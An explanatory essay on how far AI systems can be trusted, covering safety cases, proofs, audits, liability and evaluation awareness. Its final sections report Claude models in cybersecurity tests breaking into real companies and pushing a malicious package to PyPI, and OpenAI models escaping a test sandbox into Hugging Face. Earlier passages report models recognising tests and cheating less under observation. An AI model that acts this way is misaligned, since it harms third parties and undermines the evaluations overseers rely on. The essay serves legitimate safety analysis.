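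None of the sixteen example arguments that Clymer and colleagues assessed got full marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concluded that inability arguments had fairly well-established methods but would stop working as models improved. The other kinds of argument, which would have to replace them when more was at stake, had no such methods. AISI therefore began to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed. One of these, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), relies on training AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a judge.

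Developers have since published a few cases for real models. Google DeepMind's case rests on a model's inability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) present five tests of whether a model can get round oversight and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its situation. They claim that a model that does not succeed on these tests is almost certainly incapable of such harm, and none of the models they tested reached a worrying level.

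For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They praised its clear structure but found that it never defined "severe harm". They also challenged the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do such harm. Ordinary controls have failed even when nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

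Neither company meant to do harm, so these accidents don't show that a scheming model could succeed. But they weaken the premise, because a model with access to the same systems might only need to make a change that looked like an honest mistake. Barrett and colleagues also noted that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack, because they make a model more useful. An inability case therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a statement of what evidence would invalidate it.

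Anthropic has published more cases than DeepMind, but it calls them risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misbehaving autonomously in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were estimating the risk, not arguing that it was below a level fixed in advance. Their choice of term is candid, but without such a level it is hard to say what finding would have counted against release. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview that April.

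METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of these reports and saw some unpublished material. In one report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a survey about use of the model, which had too few respondents and leading or overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests. The review shows that an outsider with enough access can stop a safety case from becoming a formality. It also shows that a developer can reach the right conclusion from a bad argument, which is worrying because the developer might have only that argument for the next model.

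Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. Anthropic argues, in part, that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic learned only by reviewing old records that models had had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and had broken into real websites three times. In a safety case, this is a rebutting defeater, meaning direct evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice. Zvi also thought that models' ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence more than Anthropic acknowledged.

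A broader objection applies to relying on any argument made before release. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing its wider use as an agent inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that evaluation before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main safeguard. Supporters of safety cases can accept much of this. A safety case can commit the developer to a gradual release and state which observations would require the release to stop. Such a case would support the next step of the release more strongly than later ones.

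Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal body to approve a model's safety case before broad deployment, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The company that wants to release the model therefore both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which requires a mathematical guarantee, a stronger standard than a persuasive argument. The guarantee has three components. A **world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a proven upper limit on the probability that it will not.

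For the refund agent, the world model might let customers send any message and let the payment provider accept a payment, reject it or time out. The specification might be that no order ever receives more than $200. If a small program between the agent and the payment provider keeps a running total for each order, a proof about that program, unlike a trial, can cover every possible message, including tricks no fraudster has thought of yet. The proof also doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's neural network, because the program blocks an excessive payment whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

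The retailer would also like a proof that the agent never pays a refund the customer isn't owed. But whether a refund is owed may depend on whether a vase was already broken when the parcel arrived, which the retailer's systems don't record. The same difficulty is much worse for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. The specification would need a formal definition of harm, and the world model would need to predict what each user would do with the advice and what would happen next.

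Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. The $200 limit is about level 3, a hand-written rule for one limited property. Their scale for world models runs from having no model to proving that a specification holds in all possible worlds. They expect engineers to mix levels, for example by modelling a machine's sensors strictly and its human users loosely. If the proof holds for everything a person might do, the model doesn't need to predict what that person will do.

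Critics reply that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues' first answer is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each of the agent's 10,000 monthly requests is a step. If the world model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong about each, the guarantee for the month is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent requires a chance of error of about one in 195,000. By the failure-free test described earlier, showing this from observation alone would take about 585,000 correct predictions in a row. The proof has moved the statistical problem from the agent to the world model. That is progress where the model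 is simple or rests on well-tested physics, but much less where it must describe people.

They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and verification requires one that people can check. Their best answer is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly so that others can dispute them. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but a well-made safety case does this too.

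Researchers are still some way from providing such guarantees for general-purpose systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but describes verifiable world models as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents, as they explore their surroundings, learn models that are open to formal analysis. Even a model that predicts well may not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

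### Cheaper proofs and what they cover

Progress has been much faster on proofs about software. In formal verification, an engineer writes down exactly what a program should do, and a proof checker such as Lean or Coq checks every step of a proof that the program does it. For decades this was too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (Brendan, 2026, *Leanstral and the Economics of Proof*).

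AI can now write many of these proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, one theorem at a time. The agent had up to thirty attempts to write each proof, and Coq either accepted the attempt or returned the step that had failed. Other software blocked cheats such as marking an unfinished proof as complete. The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once, and another 217 about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Earlier AI systems had proved about 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material.

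Nobody has to trust the agent in this arrangement, because the checker rejects wrong proofs no matter how many the agent produces or how convincing they look. This is a rare case in which an unreliable system can produce work more dependable than itself.

The fall in cost is large but hard to measure. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) used an old rule of thumb, adjusted for the difficulty of research mathematics, to estimate how long people would need to put OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow into a form that Lean could check. The estimate was 132,800 hours, and OpenAI took 17. However, the 17 hours are elapsed time on a company's computers, while the larger figure is human labour, so the ratio overstates the saving in money. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's theorems with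 an AI agent would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in model fees. If a person-year costs $200,000, the 20 person-years spent on the original proofs would cost $4 million, so the agent would cost about a quarter to a half as much.

Much of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. People had already written the theorems that Kan and colleagues' agent proved. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, expects engineers to spend their effort on specifications and on defining what "correct" means. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that wrote both specifications and proofs for three existing programs, with almost no human labour. They produced over 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But somebody still has to read the specifications, because an agent might prove that a refund program never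 crashes when the retailer wanted proof that it never pays the same refund twice.

A blogger's test of a verified program shows both the strength and the limits of proof. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used tool for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original for any file under a gigabyte. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had another AI agent attack the program with more than 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is remarkable for software of this kind. It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program, and the proof relied on that software working correctly.

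Verifying code also does not verify the model, since even a proven payment limit leaves the agent's decisions below it unchecked. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that such methods were practical even for more modest software. *The Singapore Consensus* suggests moving some of what a network has learned into code that people can verify, but illustrates the limits of this with a physicist who can usually write a program to steer a rocket after discovering how, but cannot write down how they recognise their own mother. A retailer can likewise put the refund arithmetic, the spending limits and the rules on opening customer records into verified code. The neural network would still decide whether a photograph shows real damage, and the evidence for that part would have to come from tests and a record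 of use.

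## The case for trusting accountable institutions instead of systems

In 2022 a passenger named Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that Moffatt could pay the full fare and apply for the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued in effect before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

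Some philosophers reason about trust much as the tribunal reasoned about blame. In their view, only those who can answer for a chatbot's failures can earn trust, such as the company that built it, the business that uses it and the regulator that permits it. The chatbot can be more or less reliable, but it can't earn trust because it can't pay compensation, lose a licence or feel bound by a promise.

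Measured records and safety cases also depend on trust in institutions, because a customer who distrusts the company that produced them has little reason to believe them.

### Trust and goodwill

The argument uses a narrower idea of trust than willingness to depend on something that might fail. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, whereas we can rely on them because of their habits, fears or wish for profit. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he did not keep those habits for their sake.

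In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) applied the distinction between reliance and trust to medicine. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, but a patient in pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. The doctor cares about the patient and has a duty to try to help. An AI system has no motives, and it would be odd to blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

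A stethoscope isn't trustworthy in this sense either, but that does no harm, because the patient trusts the doctor who uses it. Hatherley worries that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors would have a duty to defer to them, and patients would depend on something that cannot care about them.

Hatherley's argument doesn't show that patients should trust institutions instead, because it covers only trust between persons. A company may not have goodwill either. In Baier's example, customers who fear that someone has poisoned a shop's food can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust the shopkeeper not to want them harmed. An outsider usually has much better evidence that an AI company wants profit than that it has goodwill. Fines and audits work mainly by making carelessness unprofitable, so by Baier's standard they make a company safer to rely on without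 making it trustworthy.

AI agents also fit part of Baier's account, which describes trust as leaving someone in charge of something one values, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds that discretion, which is untrustworthy even if the babysitter means well. Unlike a stethoscope, a refund agent has discretion, and it exceeds that discretion if it opens the records of customers who never contacted it. Supporters of the institutional view can reply that the retailer gave the agent its discretion and must answer for how the agent uses it.

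### Well-placed trust

In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more trust is a foolish aim, because people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. To do so, they have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task, and they need evidence simple enough to use. One of her examples is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to trust it. A retailer could do the same by promising to make good any mistake by its refund agent.

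O'Neill is also wary of audits. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she complained that targets and performance indicators led professionals to focus on meeting them instead of serving the public. She wanted professionals to account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. An AI company could give an auditor hundreds of completed checklists without accounting for its work in this way.

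### Is a reliable process enough?

Other philosophers think goodwill is irrelevant. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defended what they called computational reliabilism, which extends Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. People who see a tree are justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. In the same way, people can be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation that nobody could follow step by step.

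Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical AI. A doctor can judge whether a system is reliable from how engineers tested it, whether its results hold up when conditions change, its past successes and failures, and what experts know about the problem. The doctor doesn't need to understand the neural network or believe that it cares about patients.

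The two sides agree on more than it seems. Durán and Jongsma accept that being justified in believing something isn't enough to justify acting on it, so a doctor who rightly believes a prognosis still has to decide what to do. Applying O'Neill's test of competence to a hospital that uses AI requires much the same evidence as computational reliabilism does.

Computational reliabilism and the institutional view differ over what happens when a reliable process goes wrong. Suppose a system reads 10,000 scans and misses 50 tumours. According to computational reliabilism, doctors may have been justified in believing all 10,000 results, including the 50 wrong ones. That is a reasonable account of belief, but it doesn't settle what anyone owes the 50 patients. Under the institutional view, the hospital or the developer must explain the errors and compensate the patients. It must also produce evidence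 of reliability beforehand, so that patients don't have to discover that the system is faulty.

Somebody must also have the power to withdraw permission to use a system. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software. Somebody needs the same power over a hospital's AI system, however high its accuracy score.

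Accountable institutions are no substitute for evidence of reliability, however. Most patients would prefer a system that misses 50 tumours to a fully accountable hospital that misses 100. But accountable institutions can make it more likely that the evidence exists and is reported honestly.

### Claims that outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues pointed out that AI companies had published many ethical principles but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. They wanted companies to make claims precise enough to check, and proposed ten mechanisms to help, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared records of incidents and more secure hardware.

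Audits have since received much of the attention. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) as a rigorous check by a third party with deep access to unpublished information. They argue that publishing more will not be enough, because many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also argue that the auditor should examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm there before any customer uses it.

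An audit's value depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

- **Level 1** is the best that auditors do now. It covers a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more unpublished information and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
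- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less on trust. At level 4, the auditor monitors continuously and can rule out any deception that matters.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now no auditor can rule out that a frontier developer has hidden something important.

For deeper audits, developers would have to share details of how a model works and how they trained it, provide records of decisions, and let auditors interview staff. Because developers worry about leaks, an auditor might read the most sensitive material on company premises under a confidentiality agreement. Cryptography may also help. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, lists several methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A vendor might use one to prove that a retailer's refund agent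 runs on the model the auditor tested, without sharing the model.

Audits, like test results, go out of date when a system is updated, so Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

### Plans to audit frontier developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors must also be free of financial conflicts, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety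 Measures Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. OpenAI endorsed the law, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which requires it to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company decides in the plan how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, so a company with a lax plan could follow it faithfully and receive a clean report. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue at which the law applies, and $3 million for each later one.

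California has focused on who may audit AI. Its legislature passed a bill, SB 813, that requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). A companion measure bars anyone not on a state register from auditing AI, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which advised lawmakers on these measures, adds that Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

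At the national level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

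*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They do not have to set minimum internal standards for their controls until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work before there is a standard to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough audit and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design its controls. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Similar doubts apply to the government's own checks, because people cannot judge whether to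 trust a reviewer whose criteria are secret. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaign groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models.

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The nearest equivalents so far are the outside reviews, described earlier, of Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's safety case. Both companies cooperated, so those reviews do not show what happens when a company resists. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can still strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

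### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond the American laws by requiring a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If it does, the provider signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and household appliances.

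For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams, the provider assesses its own system. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied official European standards. AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices, goes through the existing process for those products. The outside assessor, called a notified body, is usually a private firm that a national authority has approved and the manufacturer pays.

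A CE mark on a hiring system may therefore mean only that its provider believes it meets the rules. The provider must still keep documents that the authorities can inspect. If it breaks its obligations, it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the cap is lower for small companies. It must also repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system keeps learning in use and the original assessment described the change.

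Most of these duties have not begun. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones because the technical standards were not ready. Until these duties begin, people cannot generally require a CE mark under the AI Act before trusting a hiring system.

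### Liability and insurance

Liability law determines who pays after a failure, which affects who tries to prevent it. Each month, the refund agent described earlier made five mistaken payments of $5,000 each. A check that cost $5,000 a month and stopped them would prevent $25,000 in monthly losses. The vendor has a strong financial reason to build the check only if it, rather than the retailer, bears those losses.

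Victims of AI failures may struggle to prove that anyone was careless, because the company holds the logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses this by treating software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove negligence, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof too difficult even then, the court can presume the product was defective. The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their property, so it would not help a retailer whose AI system had issued too many refunds.

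Liability deters less when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $1 billion loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Insurance can help, and it gives an outsider a reason to examine the system closely, since an insurer that charges too little to cover a bad system loses its own money.

Insurers have begun to link coverage to testing. The AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, has a certificate called AIUC-1. Desai describes a joint scheme with an American accountants' body that combines this certificate with an established security audit and retests agents every three months. A vendor that updates its agent monthly could still deploy and replace two in three versions without a retest.

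AI is hard to insure because one fault can affect every customer at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. It needs about $10 million a year in premiums to cover the expected losses. If the failures are independent, there is less than one chance in 500 that it will have to pay for more than 20 of them in a year. But if all the retailers use the same model, and the risk is a faulty update that would make them all fail together, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion, or a hundred years' premiums. The expected loss is the same, but few insurers could survive losing that much at once.

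### When the company pays its auditor

The most familiar objection to audits is that auditors depend on the companies they examine. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved Enron's false accounts. The Transparency Coalition replies that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest, since Andersen collapsed afterwards. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

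Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. The White House accord borrows the idea of an independent committee of directors but has no equivalent of the inspectors.

Aviation has an even closer conflict of interest. The American regulator doesn't have enough experts to do everything itself, so it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the regulator more control over who these employees are and made it an offence for managers to put improper pressure on them. AI regulators are also short of experts and may make similar compromises.

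The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. In the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

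AI audits are harder to repeat than smoke measurements, and few firms have the skill to do them, so random assignment might sometimes send a weak auditor to a difficult case. The central fund would be easier to copy, and there is already a need for one. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, as Stan reported in the article on California's bill. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack to do the work.

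Money from outside the industry is scarce too. AVERI, an institute that Brundage founded to promote audits, has accepted donations from the AI Underwriting Company and from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Illinois's new law already lets the state charge large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme, and legislators could extend that charge to pay for auditors whom the state assigns.

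## The case that reliability evidence falls short for the most capable systems

Even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest can report only what existing tests can detect. Some researchers and campaigners think those tests cannot yet justify trust in the most capable AI systems. Few of them would object to a retailer trusting an AI agent that has a good record of handling refunds. They worry about systems that could do enormous harm, may recognise when they are being tested, and run as thousands of identical copies.

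Some of these critics want development to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, signed the statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, which is impossible if the first serious failure kills everyone.

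Others accept much of the diagnosis but don't want a ban. Anthropic says that training extremely powerful models to reliably behave as intended is an unsolved problem. It supports a coordinated, verifiable "pacing" of development but continues to release more capable models. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that models are getting harder to test and looks to policymakers for remedies. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave, and that this makes overseeing them in use more important.

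### Failures too rare or too new for any record

Showing that a system fails less often than a rate p takes about 3/p uses without a failure, and a system that fails at exactly that rate would, on average, fail three times in that many uses. A retailer can afford three wrong refunds during such a test. But if people gave AI agents 100 million tasks a day, and one task in 10 billion ended in a disaster that killed thousands, there would be a disaster about every 100 days. It would take about 300 days without one to show that the rate was lower. If it were not lower, the public would probably find out from the disasters.

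Some failures are missing from the record because no earlier system was able to cause them. A model too weak to break into a company's computers will have no break-ins on its record. Because that record reflects inability rather than restraint, it is no reason to trust a more capable successor. The methods described earlier for carrying an old version's record over to a new one require confidence that the new version is no more dangerous, and a large gain in ability undermines that confidence.

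### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. In 2015, American regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in ordinary driving. Repeating the official test would never have revealed this. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

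Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests, fails at rate a when it does, and fails at rate b when it does not. The tester will measure

failure rate in tests = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a model recognises 96 per cent of its tests as tests, never fails those and fails 5 per cent of the rest, its measured failure rate is 0.2 per cent. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will fail 5 per cent of the time, 25 times the measured rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 0.2 per cent estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 5 per cent.

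The 96 per cent in the example is real, but the rest is a worst case. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. However, a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may not reach the right answer, or behave differently because of it. If it considered this just as often during ordinary work, it might be unable to distinguish that work from an evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude more generally that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

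Anthropic has tried to measure whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects what its models do. Investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits, and a judge scored how strongly that activity linked recognising the test to a particular choice. The link met the scoring threshold in 43 per cent of audits, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

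*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one very artificial task and calls it very tentative. A laboratory in Singapore found that several Chinese models also recognised safety tests and changed their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

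*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, is the best evidence against a simple version of the worry, that models behave better when they know they are being tested. It compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six behaved worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its behaviour. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and a false purpose had the opposite effect from the true one.

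These results are more consistent than they seem, because the sentence that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating also revealed to the model what the benchmark measured. If guessing a test's purpose affects a model's behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested, today's tests may make some models look worse than they are. That is reassuring about those models, but the method remains a concern because a more capable model should guess the purpose correctly more often, which would improve its scores even if its ordinary behaviour did not improve.

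### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In several incidents in 2026, models treated the real world as a test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

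In each test, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in the prompt that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the internet connected.

One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the intended target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

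Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to enter the company's database.

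The third incident involved an unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real. Anthropic later restarted the model from earlier points in the run and found that it usually carried on, so the first stop may have been luck. A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

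Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed the prompt. It changed its view in September after further experiments. Its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the original evidence one piece at a time, and the copies were much more likely to judge it real than the model had been during the run.

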